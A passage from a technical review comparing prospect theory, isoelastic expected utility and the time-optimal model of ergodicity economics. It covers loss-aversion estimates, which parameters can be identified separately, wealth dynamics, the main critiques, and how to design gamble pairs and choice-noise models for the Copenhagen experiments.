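Most researchers use the obvious reference point, zero. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) covers 522 estimates of λ. About 75% of them took zero as the reference point, 11% the status quo and 3% the person's expectations.

Researchers also have to choose the formulas. In the same collection, 58% of the estimates used power functions like the one above, 14% used a straight line and 10% used an exponential curve. Researchers have proposed several alternatives for w too. The formulas produce predictions only in combination, so a poor result may come from one formula rather than from the theory, as Tversky and Kahneman warned about their own estimates. A 2006 comparison of many such combinations rejected a commonly used one, which had a power value function, a two-parameter weighting function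 and a standard rule for noise.

### Parameters that can stand in for each other

More parameters do not help much if they cannot be estimated separately from the choices. Without probability weighting, a person accepts a coin toss over doing nothing when the gain is more than λ^(1/α) times the loss. This threshold is 2.5 with λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88, and also with λ = 1.9 and α = 0.70, so people with either pair of values accept and refuse the same tosses, whatever the stakes. To separate α from λ, a researcher needs other choices, such as those between gambles with only gains.

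The sensitivity parameter β, which measures how strongly a difference in value affects the probability of a choice, can also be hard to separate from α. When α falls from 0.88 to 0.70, the value of a 400 kroner gain falls from 195 to 66. A β about three times as large offsets this when the amounts are of similar size, so the data may not distinguish a more curved value function with a high β from a less curved one with a lower β.

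Some gambles also can't separate probability weighting from other parameters. Wakker shows that if every gamble has a single prize and otherwise pays nothing, raising both w(p) and the value of the prize to the same power leaves every choice unchanged, so a value function with any amount of curvature fits as well as a linear one. In even-chance gambles with one gain and one loss, only the weights at 50% matter, and changing λ can have the same effect as changing them. Meder and colleagues left weighting out of their version of prospect theory, a decision that critics dispute.

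If gains and losses have different exponents, λ depends on the currency unit. A person with an exponent of 0.9 for gains, 0.8 for losses and a λ of 2 in kroner has a λ of about 3.2 in øre (hundredths of a krone), even though their choices are the same. Brown and colleagues note that using the same exponent for gains and losses avoids this, and 190 of the 302 estimates based on power functions were made this way.

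### How loss averse people are

The 1992 loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 still appears in financial models, though it comes from 25 students who had no money at stake. The published version of the meta-analysis, by Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and gives a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

The mean is more certain than the value for any particular person or study. According to the working paper, reported estimates range from 0.04 to more than 23, and half of them lie between 1.34 and 2.38. Part of the spread comes from how researchers summarise participants' estimates. In the 85 cases that report both the mean and the median, the means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people have very high values.

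An earlier meta-analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data of 17 articles on gambles with gains and losses, and found an average λ of only 1.31. The kind of participant may also matter, since about half the studies in the larger collection used university populations. In three surveys of the general US population, with 3,000 people in total and real payments, around half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that contained a loss and had a negative expected value. A comparison of models should therefore let λ vary widely between people and allow values below 1.

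None of these parameters describes how wealth changes from one choice to the next. A person with the 1992 medians refuses both "+500 or −400" and "×1.5 or ×0.6" at every balance, because the possible gain is always 1.25 times the loss. Repeated refusals forgo money under additive dynamics but avoid a long-run loss under multiplicative dynamics. Prospect theory has no term for this difference, so nothing in it implies that α, λ or w should change when the dynamics do.

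## Specifying the time-optimal model, in which wealth dynamics set the utility function

The time-optimal model is based on the rule by which wealth changes from one choice to the next, which prospect theory leaves out. A researcher who knows this rule can calculate the utility function without a parameter for individual preferences.

### One coin, two averages

For the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the expected factor is 1.05 per toss, but a single player loses about 5% per toss in the long run. To derive the second figure, suppose that H of T tosses come up heads. Starting wealth x₀ then becomes

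x_T = x₀ × 1.5^H × 0.6^(T−H).

The average factor per toss is the T-th root of the total factor, which is 1.5^(H/T) × 0.6^(1−H/T). In a long run the share of heads, H/T, approaches one half, so the average factor approaches

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

For players who start with 1,000 kroner, expected wealth after 100 tosses is about 131,500 kroner, but median wealth is about 5 kroner. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and about 14% of players get that many. More than half of the expected wealth comes from players who get 71 or more heads, and only about one in 60,000 does.

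The problem here is a failure of ergodicity, a term from nineteenth-century physics. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its average along one long history converges to that value with probability one. Averaging an ergodic quantity over many players in one round therefore shows what one player will experience on average over many rounds.

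Wealth in the multiplicative game is not ergodic, because its expected value grows while nearly every player's wealth shrinks. The change in kroner is not ergodic either, since a win brings 500 kroner at a balance of 1,000 but only 50 at a balance of 100. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. At every balance, it is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 for a win and ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511 for a loss, and it averages −0.053 both across players and over time. This matches the earlier growth rate, because e^(−0.053) ≈ 0.949.

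With "+500 or −400", wealth is again not ergodic, because its expected value rises by 50 kroner per toss. But here the change in kroner per toss is ergodic, and its time average and expected value are both 50.

### From growth to η = 0 and η = 1

The model assumes that people choose the gamble that would make their wealth grow fastest if it were repeated indefinitely. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) describe this as choosing the option whose probability of leaving the person richer than the alternative would have approaches 1 over time.

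Under additive dynamics, wealth after T rounds is the starting wealth plus T changes, Δx₁ to Δx_T. The growth per round is the average of these changes. By the law of large numbers it approaches their expected value, written E[Δx]:

(x_T − x₀) / T → E[Δx].

The fastest-growing gamble is the one with the highest expected change in wealth. A person with linear utility would also choose it, so η = 0.

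Under multiplicative dynamics, wealth is the starting wealth times T factors, r₁ to r_T. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the same law applies:

(ln x_T − ln x₀) / T → E[ln r].

A person with logarithmic utility (η = 1) and current wealth x compares gambles by E[ln(x·r)] = ln x + E[ln r]. Since ln x is the same for every option, this person also picks the gamble with the highest growth rate.

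A person with 1,059.5 points chooses between a wide gamble, +440.5 or −241.5, and a narrow one, +309.5 or −144.5. If these amounts stay fixed from round to round, the wide gamble adds 99.5 points per round on average and the narrow one 82.5, so the model predicts the wide gamble. The same outcomes can also be written as factors that multiply wealth, ×1.416 or ×0.772 for the wide gamble and ×1.292 or ×0.864 for the narrow one. If these factors stay fixed instead, the wide gamble multiplies wealth by about 1.045 per round over many rounds and the narrow one by 1.056, so the model predicts the narrow gamble. The possible outcomes of a single toss are the same in both cases, so a person with a fixed η or fixed prospect theory parameters would choose the same way both times.

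### Other dynamics

Peters and Adamou extend the derivation to dynamics that are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. In a very short time dt, wealth changes by

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dB,

where a(x) is the steady drift, dB is random noise and b(x) is the size of the fluctuations that the noise causes. Both a and b may depend on wealth. The aim is to find a function u(x) whose own drift and fluctuations are the same at every level of wealth. A fluctuation of size b(x) in wealth moves u by about u′(x) · b(x), so this product has to be constant:

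u′(x) = constant / b(x).

The utility function is therefore steep where wealth fluctuates little and flat where it fluctuates a lot.

| Size of fluctuations | Utility function | η |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the same at all levels of wealth | x | 0 |
| proportional to √x | √x | 0.5 |
| proportional to x | ln x | 1 |

Gabriel Cramer suggested the square-root utility function to Bernoulli in 1728. In general, fluctuations proportional to x^η lead to isoelastic utility with the same η. If fluctuations shrink quickly enough as wealth rises, the utility function curves upward, and the behaviour that economists call risk seeking makes wealth grow fastest.

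The method works only if the drift also has the right form:

a(x) = k · b(x) + ½ b(x) · b′(x), for some constant k.

Many ordinary situations fail this condition. For example, when someone invests part of a fixed salary in shares, the fluctuations in their wealth are proportional to their wealth, so the condition requires the drift to be proportional to wealth too. But the salary adds a constant amount to the drift, so no utility function of this kind exists.

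Peters and Adamou also prove the reverse, that for every invertible utility function there is a wealth dynamic under which maximising expected utility maximises growth. A researcher who could choose the dynamic after seeing the data could therefore explain almost any attitude to risk. The model makes a prediction that could fail only when the dynamic is fixed independently of the choices, as it is in the Copenhagen experiment, where the experimenter sets it.

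Since both theories end up maximising the expected value of some function of wealth, it is fair to ask where exactly they part. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, answers with five axioms about preferences between wealth processes. Four of them are close to those of expected utility theory:

- A person can rank all processes consistently.
- No process is so good or so bad that mixing in a tiny amount of it always decides the ranking.
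- Mixing two processes with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them.
- More money is at least as good as less.

The first four axioms leave the utility function open, so each person could have their own. The fifth, the ergodicity axiom, removes this freedom by requiring a person to prefer one process to another exactly when its transformed wealth has the higher growth rate over an infinitely long time.

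### Kelly's gambler and Samuelson's objection

The idea of maximising growth is much older than the name "ergodicity economics", which Peters and Adamou use for their research programme. They trace the idea to the 1870s, but its most famous version is Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable communication channel. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

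Suppose a gambler receives tips that are right 60% of the time and bets on them at even money. Betting everything maximises expected capital, which grows by 20% per bet, but the first wrong tip ruins the gambler. Verkes, in a university report on Kelly's method, derives that growth is highest when the gambler stakes a share 2p − 1 of current capital, where p is the probability that the tip is right. Here that share is 20%, and capital grows by about 2% per bet in the long run.

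The economist Paul Samuelson objected that many people had mistaken this for a general rule of rational choice. His best-known attack is *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011). He accepted the mathematics, conceding in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, also reprinted in 2011) that the growth maximiser "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", where N is the number of plays. But Samuelson was acting on his own taste for risk, and a strategy that almost certainly leaves someone richer need not give them the highest expected utility.

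A person with η = 0.3 accepts one toss of the 1.5/0.6 coin, because the average of 1.5^0.7 and 0.6^0.7 is about 1.014, which is more than 1. For T independent tosses, the corresponding number is 1.014^T, so adding rounds never makes this person choose like a growth maximiser. They accept even 1,000 tosses in a row, although they will almost certainly lose practically everything, because their utility function makes the tiny chance of an enormous fortune worth the risk.

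Whether that is a defect of the person or of growth maximisation depends on whether one accepts expected utility as the standard. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's strategy on the practical grounds that it has the highest median wealth and takes the least time to reach large goals, but warns that it can call for extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks good. The model misdescribes the behaviour of anyone with the tastes Samuelson had in mind, and only data can show how many such people there are.

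### Two numbers in advance, and what they depend on

Peters and Adamou argue that expected utility theory is circular in practice, because researchers observe choices, fit a utility function to them and then report that people maximise it. Their model predicts η = 0 under additive dynamics and η = 1 under multiplicative dynamics before anyone has made a choice, so each person's η must rise by exactly 1 when the dynamics change from additive to multiplicative. The change matters because people with logarithmic utility and growth maximisers behave identically when all the gambles are multiplicative, as Collins points out in a blog post.

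These predictions assume that the person knows the wealth dynamic and cares about the very long run. Peters and Gell-Mann say their method offers little insight into one-shot gambles, such as a coin toss after which the player dies. They consider such gambles unrealistic because almost every bet affects what a person can do afterwards.

*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, concludes that the long run can take a very long time to arrive when the risks are large. Suppose that, under multiplicative dynamics, one person always takes the narrow gamble from before, another always takes the wide one, and their tosses are independent. After 160 rounds, the number of choices in one of Skjold and colleagues' sessions, the first person has only about a 64% chance of being ahead. Reaching 95% takes more than 3,000 rounds. A participant who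 thinks only about the current session therefore has a much weaker reason to prefer the narrow gamble than they would have over an unlimited number of rounds.

Additive dynamics have a different problem, because they can put people into debt. Collins simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and tossed a coin 100 times, winning $50 or losing $40 each time. By the end, 87% had gained money, but 54% had fallen below zero at some point. Linear utility maximises growth only if people in debt can keep playing. If reaching zero means ruin, a growth maximiser might refuse the game.

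The strict model also doesn't allow for personal differences. It predicts the same η for everyone in the same situation, so it can only treat differences between cautious and bold participants as error. Lawson suggests multiplying the η that the dynamic requires by a personal factor. Someone with a factor of 1.5 would then have η = 1.5 under multiplicative dynamics, but everyone would still have η = 0 under additive dynamics, because the required η there is 0. A researcher can instead let each person's η vary around 0 and 1, which is more realistic but weakens the prediction.

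### A growth rate that nearly everyone would reject

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) constructed a case in which the obviously worse option has the higher growth rate. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two multiplicative processes.

Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, with certainty. After three rounds the person has a thousandth of a cent.

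In each round, Process B has a 99.99% chance of multiplying wealth by 10 and a 0.01% chance of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000), which leaves essentially nothing. A person who starts with $10,000 has a 0.9999³, or about 99.97%, chance of three good rounds, after which they have $10 million.

Growth rates are easiest to compare in powers of ten per round:

A: −3,

B: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) ≈ −19.

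Process A has the higher growth rate, so the time-optimal model predicts that people choose it. Virtually everyone would choose B.

Doctor and colleagues show that one can adjust the probability and size of the disaster to get an equally absurd result for any finite number of rounds. This answers the possible defence that three rounds are not a long run. The absurdity comes from the logarithm, which treats the gap between a thousandth of a cent and 10^(−199,996) dollars as enormous, although both are practically worthless. A person with a fixed η of 1 would therefore choose A as well. Expected utility theory can avoid this by allowing another function, such as one with η = 0.5, which makes B far better. The time-optimal model can't use another function, because multiplicative dynamics dictate the logarithm.

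The example is a serious objection to treating growth as a universal standard of rationality, but it has little bearing on choices between factors such as 1.184 and 0.649, where no outcome comes near zero in a single round.

Doctor and colleagues also reject Peters and Gell-Mann's reason for replacing expected utility, which is that an expected value is relevant only to a group that shares its resources, or to an individual when the quantity is ergodic. Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility weighs possibilities before a single decision. Nobody has to receive the average, so the theory needs no assumption about time or ergodicity. They add that people care about what they can consume along the way, for example while raising children, not just how fast their wealth grows. They also object to how Meder and colleagues applied the rival theories.

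### Is the model testable?

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that any general theory of risky choice must include psychology. Eleven proponents of ergodicity economics answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They read the critique as saying that the model applies only where no uncertainty remains, and reply that uncertainty is large.

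The 1.5/0.6 coin shows how such a disagreement can arise. With more tosses, the average growth rate becomes more certain, but wealth becomes less certain. After 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the average growth rate is 0.046, yet a player one standard deviation above the median has nearly 100 times the median wealth. In a rejoinder, Ford and Kay say that the proponents misread their paper and have not answered its criticism.

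Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, makes the harshest charge, which is that the programme has produced almost nothing that evidence could refute. Toda begins with an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. If shares have an expected return μ and a volatility σ, and the safe asset returns r, the growth-maximising share of wealth to put in shares is

(μ − r) / σ².

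An investor with isoelastic utility divides the growth maximiser's allocation to shares by η. If shares have an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe return is 2%, the growth maximiser puts 125% of their wealth in shares, borrowing the extra 25%. A person with η = 2 puts in 62.5%. Toda accepts that this prediction is testable.

In the next, more realistic problem, a person lives for three periods, earns an income in each, and decides how much to spend and how much to invest. Economists can solve this once they have specified the person's utility and how income and returns behave. Toda sees no way to solve it with growth maximisation, and finds no solution in Hulme and colleagues' statement that the two theories can be mapped onto each other. Toda also argues that the programme adds nothing to Kelly's work. It largely avoids review by economists, in Toda's view, because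 only three of Peters's 22 published papers appeared in journals even remotely related to economics.

The complaint about scope is justified. Peters and Adamou's general mapping covers many more dynamics than the additive and multiplicative ones, but it leaves out spending, and even a fixed income violates its condition on the drift. "Pseudoscience" goes too far, though, because the model requires η = 0 in one session and η = 1 in another, and each participant's choices could contradict it in either session.

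## Finding gambles on which the models disagree

An experiment can distinguish two models only with discrepant pairs, which are pairs of gambles on which the models predict different choices. Most pairs are not discrepant. If one gamble is at least as good as the other in both outcomes and better in one, it dominates the other, and a sensible person chooses it whatever their utility function.

The nine images in each session run by Skjold and colleagues can form 36 gambles, and therefore 630 pairs of gambles. In 252 of these pairs, the two gambles share an image, so the one with the better second image dominates. The other 378 pairs use four different images. Four images can form two gambles in three ways, and one gamble dominates unless the best and worst images are in the same gamble. Skjold and colleagues kept only the 126 pairs in which neither gamble dominates, one for each set of four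 images.

Linear and logarithmic utility still lead to the same choice on most of the 126 pairs. If the wide gamble has the lower expected value, people with either function take the narrow one, and if its expected value is much higher, they take the wide one. At a balance of 1,000 points, the two functions lead to different choices on only 21 of the additive pairs and 37 of the multiplicative ones. In the earlier experiment by Meder and colleagues, the functions differed on 25 of the 312 trials in a session.

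The models also overlap because they can explain the same cautious choice in different ways. A person may prefer the narrow gamble because their utility function is curved, because they are loss averse, or because they give the larger gain a weight lower than its probability.

### One pair from each session

Take a participant with 1,000 points and one pair of gambles from each of the sessions that Skjold and colleagues ran.

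| | Additive session | Multiplicative session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide gamble | +440.5 or −305.5 | ×1.446 or ×0.649 |
| Narrow gamble | +210.5 or −144.5 | ×1.184 or ×0.841 |
| Wealth after the wide gamble | 1440.5 or 694.5 | 1446 or 649 |
| Wealth after the narrow gamble | 1210.5 or 855.5 | 1184 or 841 |
| Certainty equivalents, linear utility | wide 1067.5, narrow 1033.0 | wide 1047.5, narrow 1012.5 |
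| Certainty equivalents, logarithmic utility | wide 1000.2, narrow 1017.6 | wide 968.7, narrow 997.9 |

A person with linear utility takes the wide gamble both times, and one with logarithmic utility takes the narrow gamble both times. A growth maximiser switches from linear to logarithmic utility, and so takes the wide gamble first and the narrow one second.

Somewhere between η = 0 and η = 1, a person with fixed isoelastic utility must be indifferent. This value is the pair's switching point. For the additive pair it is the η that solves

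1440.5^(1−η) + 694.5^(1−η) = 1210.5^(1−η) + 855.5^(1−η).

The equation has to be solved numerically, which gives η ≈ 0.66. The same calculation for the multiplicative pair gives η ≈ 0.55. People with η above the switching point take the narrow gamble, and people with η below it take the wide one.

Prospect theory has switching points too. Suppose that α is 1, so that value is a straight line on each side of zero, and that the person does not distort probabilities. The two additive gambles are then equally attractive when

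½ × (440.5 − 305.5λ) = ½ × (210.5 − 144.5λ).

This simplifies to 230 = 161λ, because the wide gamble wins 230 points more if it goes well and loses 161 points more if it goes badly. The switching point is λ ≈ 1.43. For the multiplicative pair, the amounts are 262 and 192, so the switching point is λ ≈ 1.36. If α is 0.88, as in the 1992 medians, the switching points fall to 1.37 and 1.33, because the curvature of the value function accounts for some of the caution.

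### What a change between sessions can rule out

If the participant takes the narrow gamble in the multiplicative session, they might have an η above 0.55, a λ above 1.36, or a wish to make their wealth grow as fast as possible. This choice is compatible with all three models, and repeating it a hundred times would not distinguish between them.

The two choices together are more informative. For a person who makes no mistakes, the possible combinations have the following explanations.

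| Additive choice | Multiplicative choice | Fixed η | Fixed λ, with α = 1 | Time-optimal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wide | wide | below 0.55 | below 1.36 | ruled out |
| narrow | narrow | above 0.66 | above 1.43 | ruled out |
| wide | narrow | 0.55 to 0.66 | 1.36 to 1.43 | predicted |
| narrow | wide | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The time-optimal model predicts the choices in the third row, but a few people with fixed parameters would also make them. Someone with an η of 0.6 takes the wide gamble in the additive session, where the switching point is above 0.6, and the narrow gamble in the multiplicative session, where it is below 0.6. They appear to adapt to the dynamics although their preferences have not changed. The same is true of someone with a λ of 1.4.

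These windows are narrow, but an experimenter doesn't know in advance how many participants fall into them. A second pair of gambles from each session closes them. In the additive session, the pair is +309.5 or −241.5 against +210.5 or −144.5. The expected gains are 34 and 33 points, so a growth maximiser takes the wide gamble, but a person with fixed isoelastic utility does so only if their η is below 0.05. In the multiplicative session, the pair is ×2.164 or ×0.427 against ×1.446 or ×0.649. A growth maximiser takes the narrow gamble because it loses about 3.1% per round in the long run, rather than 3.9%. A person with fixed isoelastic utility makes the same choice only if their η is above 0.97.

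No single η can explain both choices, because one requires an η below 0.05 and the other an η above 0.97. Prospect theory can't explain both either. With α = 1, the first choice requires a λ below 1.02 and the second a λ above 3.23. No other exponents between 0 and 1 make the two choices compatible, even if gains and losses have different exponents.

These two pairs would be a weak test on their own. Choosing correctly in the first pair gains the growth maximiser only one point on average, and a participant with two seconds to decide will often miss such a small difference. Pairs with switching points near 0.5 show more clearly whether a person is closer to 0 or to 1, because people at either value have a definite preference. But many other values would lead to the same choices in those pairs. An experiment therefore needs many pairs, with switching points spread over the whole range of plausible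 values.

Skjold and colleagues use switching points directly in one of their secondary analyses. Each wide choice puts an upper bound on the participant's η, and each narrow choice puts a lower bound on it. If the participant never made a mistake, all the lower bounds would lie below all the upper bounds, with η in between. In practice the two sets of bounds overlap, so the researchers fit a smooth curve to them and take its midpoint as the estimate of η.

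### How even chances hide probability weighting

A different overlap lies within prospect theory itself, and more pairs of the same kind can't remove it. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, an even chance of gaining G or losing L has the value

V = w⁺(½) × G^α − w⁻(½) × λ × L^α.

Taking w⁺(½) outside the brackets gives

V = w⁺(½) × [G^α − λ* × L^α], where λ* = λ × w⁻(½) / w⁺(½).

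The part in brackets is the value of the gamble to a person with loss aversion λ* and no probability weighting. If both gambles in a pair are of this kind, w⁺(½) multiplies the whole difference between their values. The sensitivity parameter β multiplies the same difference, so β and w⁺(½) affect the choices only through their product. The choices can therefore be used to estimate λ* and β × w⁺(½), but not the weights themselves.

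A person with the 1992 median parameters has a λ* of 2.25 × 0.454 / 0.421 ≈ 2.43. Suppose a second person has the same α but takes probabilities at face value, has a λ of 2.43 and is 16% less sensitive to differences in value. Both would choose the left gamble with exactly the same probability in every pair of even-chance mixed gambles, so no amount of data from such pairs could distinguish them.

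So when a study uses only these gambles, the loss aversion it reports for a person is λ*. In *On the Paradigm of Loss Aversion*, Zank (2007) argues that this combination, rather than λ alone, is what matters for behaviour. In Zank's account, prospect theory predicts loss-averse choices when a measure based on utility, corrected by one based on probability weights, is greater than 1. A person with a λ of 1.1 and weights of 0.50 for gains and 0.44 for losses has a λ* of about 0.97. They would accept an even chance of winning or losing 100 kroner, even though their value function is steeper for losses than for gains.

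Meder and colleagues omitted probability weighting because all their outcomes had the same probability. For even-chance mixed gambles, this omission does not reduce prospect theory's accuracy, provided the analysis allows λ* to be below 1. But these gambles cannot show where weighting helps, because the theory's distinctive predictions concern small and large probabilities.

### Improving the set of gambles

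Dropping dominated pairs is the easiest improvement. It frees trials for choices that reveal attitudes to risk, but it removes a check on whether participants are paying attention and have learned the images. Both Copenhagen teams therefore kept some very easy choices. Meder and colleagues included, in each session, 24 choices between gambles that shared one image, and Skjold and colleagues tested participants on single images during the learning phase.

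Removing every dominated pair takes some care. Meder and colleagues paired each of their 16 mixed gambles with the nine others that had a different gain and a different loss. In half of the resulting 144 choices, one gamble has both the larger gain and the smaller loss, although they described all 144 as non-dominated.

The amounts in the gambles determine how well the switching points are spread. In the additive session of the 2021 experiment, the nine amounts ran from −428 to +428 kroner in steps of 107, so two different gains, or two different losses, could differ only by 107, 214 or 321 kroner. With α = 1, the switching point for λ is the difference in gains divided by the difference in losses, so it can only be ⅓, ½, ⅔, 1, 1½, 2 or 3. People with a λ of 2.1 and 2.9 would have the same preference in every pair. In many pairs the two differences are equal, so a person with linear utility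 has no preference.

Skjold and colleagues chose less regular amounts, using simulations to find ones that were informative about η. The switching points of their additive gambles still change with the participant's balance, as shown below for the pair +440.5 or −305.5 against +210.5 or −144.5.

| Balance | Switching point for η |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 2,000 | 1.32 |

At 2,000 points even a person with logarithmic utility takes the wide gamble, so the pair no longer distinguishes them from a person with linear utility. Early wins would therefore make the rest of the additive session less informative, whereas the multiplicative switching points do not change with wealth. Skjold and colleagues added controls to keep wealth within a useful range. However, these controls interfere with the dynamics that the experiment is meant to study.

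### Other probabilities, and gambles with only gains or only losses

Varying the probabilities separates the two people with a λ* of 2.43. Suppose both are offered a gamble with a 10% chance of a gain and a 90% chance of a loss, and that α is 1 for simplicity. The person who distorts probabilities weights the gain by 0.186 and the loss by 0.775, and so accepts if the gain is at least 2.25 × 0.775 / 0.186 ≈ 9.4 times the loss. The person who takes probabilities at face value accepts if the gain is at least 2.43 × 0.9 / 0.1 ≈ 22 times the loss.

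*Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles* (Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues, 2022) proposes a task of this type, in which people accept or reject gambles with a gain of probability p and a loss of probability 1 − p. The paper argues that the task resembles real risky decisions, which usually involve both gains and losses.

Varying the probabilities in the Copenhagen experiments would have had two disadvantages. Participants already had to remember how each of nine images changed their wealth, and would have had to keep track of a probability as well, whereas a fair coin toss needs no explanation. The estimate of η would also have been harder to interpret. Isoelastic utility and the time-optimal model use the stated probabilities, so a participant who overweights a 10% chance would seem to have a different η for unlikely outcomes than for even chances. This could count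 against the time-optimal model even though the difference is unrelated to wealth dynamics.

Loss aversion does not affect choices between gambles with only gains. One additive pair in the set used by Skjold and colleagues is of this kind, with +440.5 or +108.5 in one gamble and +309.5 or +210.5 in the other. The better outcome in each gamble has weight w⁺(½) and the worse has weight 1 − w⁺(½), so the weight at 50% no longer cancels. A person with a straight value function takes the second, narrower gamble if w⁺(½) is below about 0.44. But a person who does not distort probabilities also takes it if their α is below about 0.71. A cautious choice on this pair could therefore come from probability weighting or from a curved value function, and a researcher needs several such pairs, preferably with different probabilities, to tell the two apart.

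Gambles with only losses do the same for the other side of the value function, but they are harder to make realistic. Ethics committees seldom let researchers take participants' own money, so the experimenter first hands over a sum and then offers gambles that can reduce it. Participants may simply subtract the loss from the sum. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports an experiment in which each person made 100 choices between lotteries presented as gains, losses or a mixture, and concludes that participants recognised that the losses were a matter of presentation and evaluated the net payment. If so, participants are choosing between smaller and larger gains when the researcher records a choice between losses, and their choices provide little evidence about how they treat losses.

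### Letting earlier answers determine the next pair

All these remedies produce a fixed list of pairs, much of which is wasted on any given person. Once a participant has refused several moderately risky gambles, the experimenter learns little from offering a much riskier one. In adaptive design, a computer chooses each pair based on the person's previous answers.

Suppose two models are equally probable. If both predict a 90% chance that the person will choose the narrow gamble, either choice leaves them equally probable. If one model predicts 90% and the other 20%, a narrow choice raises the probability of the first model from 50% to 82%, and a wide choice lowers it to 11%. The computer calculates the expected gain in information for every available pair of gambles, presents the pair with the largest gain, updates the probabilities of the models and their parameters after the person chooses,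 and repeats the process.

Choosing pairs this way can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If a participant never made mistakes and had an η between −0.5 and 1.5, each ideal pair would have its switching point in the middle of the remaining range, so each answer would halve that range. Seven answers would locate η to within 0.02. Real participants make mistakes, so the computer needs to ask many more questions, but it can still avoid those with predictable answers.

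Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) developed this approach for models of risky choice in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*. They tested it on simulated choices to try to separate expected utility, a weighted version of it, and the 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory. The method can also handle larger problems, such as the search in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) through about 16,000 pairs of gambles to separate six theories, including isoelastic expected utility and both versions of prospect theory.

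One drawback is the computation required. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) describes the search for the best design as computationally intensive and proposes a faster method, but with only 126 pairs the computation would hardly matter. A greater concern is that participants may realise their answers affect later offers. If refusing a gamble leads to a better offer, a person who wants to earn more has a reason to act more cautious than they are. Daviet (2019), in *Sequential Optimal Inference (SOI)*, raises the possibility of such strategic manipulation and suggests changing how participants are paid.

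The most serious problem arises when the computer chooses questions using the wrong model. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people who accepted or rejected mixed gambles from a set of 200. The computer assumed expected utility and asked 100 questions, chosen either adaptively or at random. When the simulated people followed expected utility, adaptive questions led to accurate predictions sooner. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, with parameters whose effects could not be reproduced under expected utility. For them, the fitted model predicted choices over the whole set worse after adaptive questions than after random ones.

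This happens because the computer mostly selects gambles that would be informative if its model were true. The fitted model then describes those gambles reasonably well at the expense of the others. Sloman and colleagues found that the bias shrank when the model assumed noisier choices, but this also weakens the conclusions a researcher can draw from a limited number of answers. They also suggest including some exploratory questions that the computer would not have chosen.

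In a comparison of the three models, the computer would consider all of them when choosing gambles. This reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, because all three may be wrong. The computer would also tend to show different gambles in the two sessions to a participant who adapts to the dynamics, so a difference in behaviour could come partly from the gambles rather than the dynamics. A fixed list wastes more trials, but the experimenter can check in advance that both sessions cover the same range of switching points.

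## Adding choice noise and estimating each person's parameters

A switching point divides people into two groups only if nobody makes mistakes. Someone who sees the same pair of gambles twice often chooses differently the second time. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, traces this finding to an experiment from 1951. People switch even within minutes, while their wealth and everything else that seems relevant stays the same, although when days pass between the choices, something in their lives may have changed.

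A model without a rule for noise gives such a record a probability of zero, so nearly every participant would refute it.

### The logistic choice rule

Both Copenhagen studies use the same rule for all their models. If Δ is the expected utility of the left gamble minus that of the right one,

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

When the gambles have the same expected utility, Δ is 0 and the probability of choosing either one is 50%. The sensitivity parameter β determines how fast the probability moves away from 50% as the difference grows. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with an extremely high β almost always picks the gamble with the higher expected utility.

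Suppose a person chooses between a wide gamble, +440.5 or −305.5, on the left and a narrow gamble, +210.5 or −144.5, on the right. With linear utility, the wide gamble has an expected utility 34.5 points higher. If β is 0.01, the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.345)) ≈ 59%. If β is 0.1, the probability is 97%.

The rule implies that people make most of their mistakes when a decision is close, which is plausible, but it makes little allowance for lapses of attention. With linear utility and a β of 0.1, the chance of choosing a gamble that yields +108.5 or −144.5 over one that yields +440.5 or −144.5 is about one in 16 million. A single wrong button press on such a pair can therefore lower the estimate of β considerably. Wilcox deals with this by adding a tremble, a small fixed probability that the person chooses at random, but the Copenhagen models have no such term.

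### How β and η trade off

The size of Δ depends on the units of utility, which change with η. The table shows this for the same pair at a balance of 1,000 points.

| η | Expected utility, narrow minus wide | Chance of narrow if β = 0.1 | Chance of narrow if β = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −34.5 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 50.1% | 99.6% |
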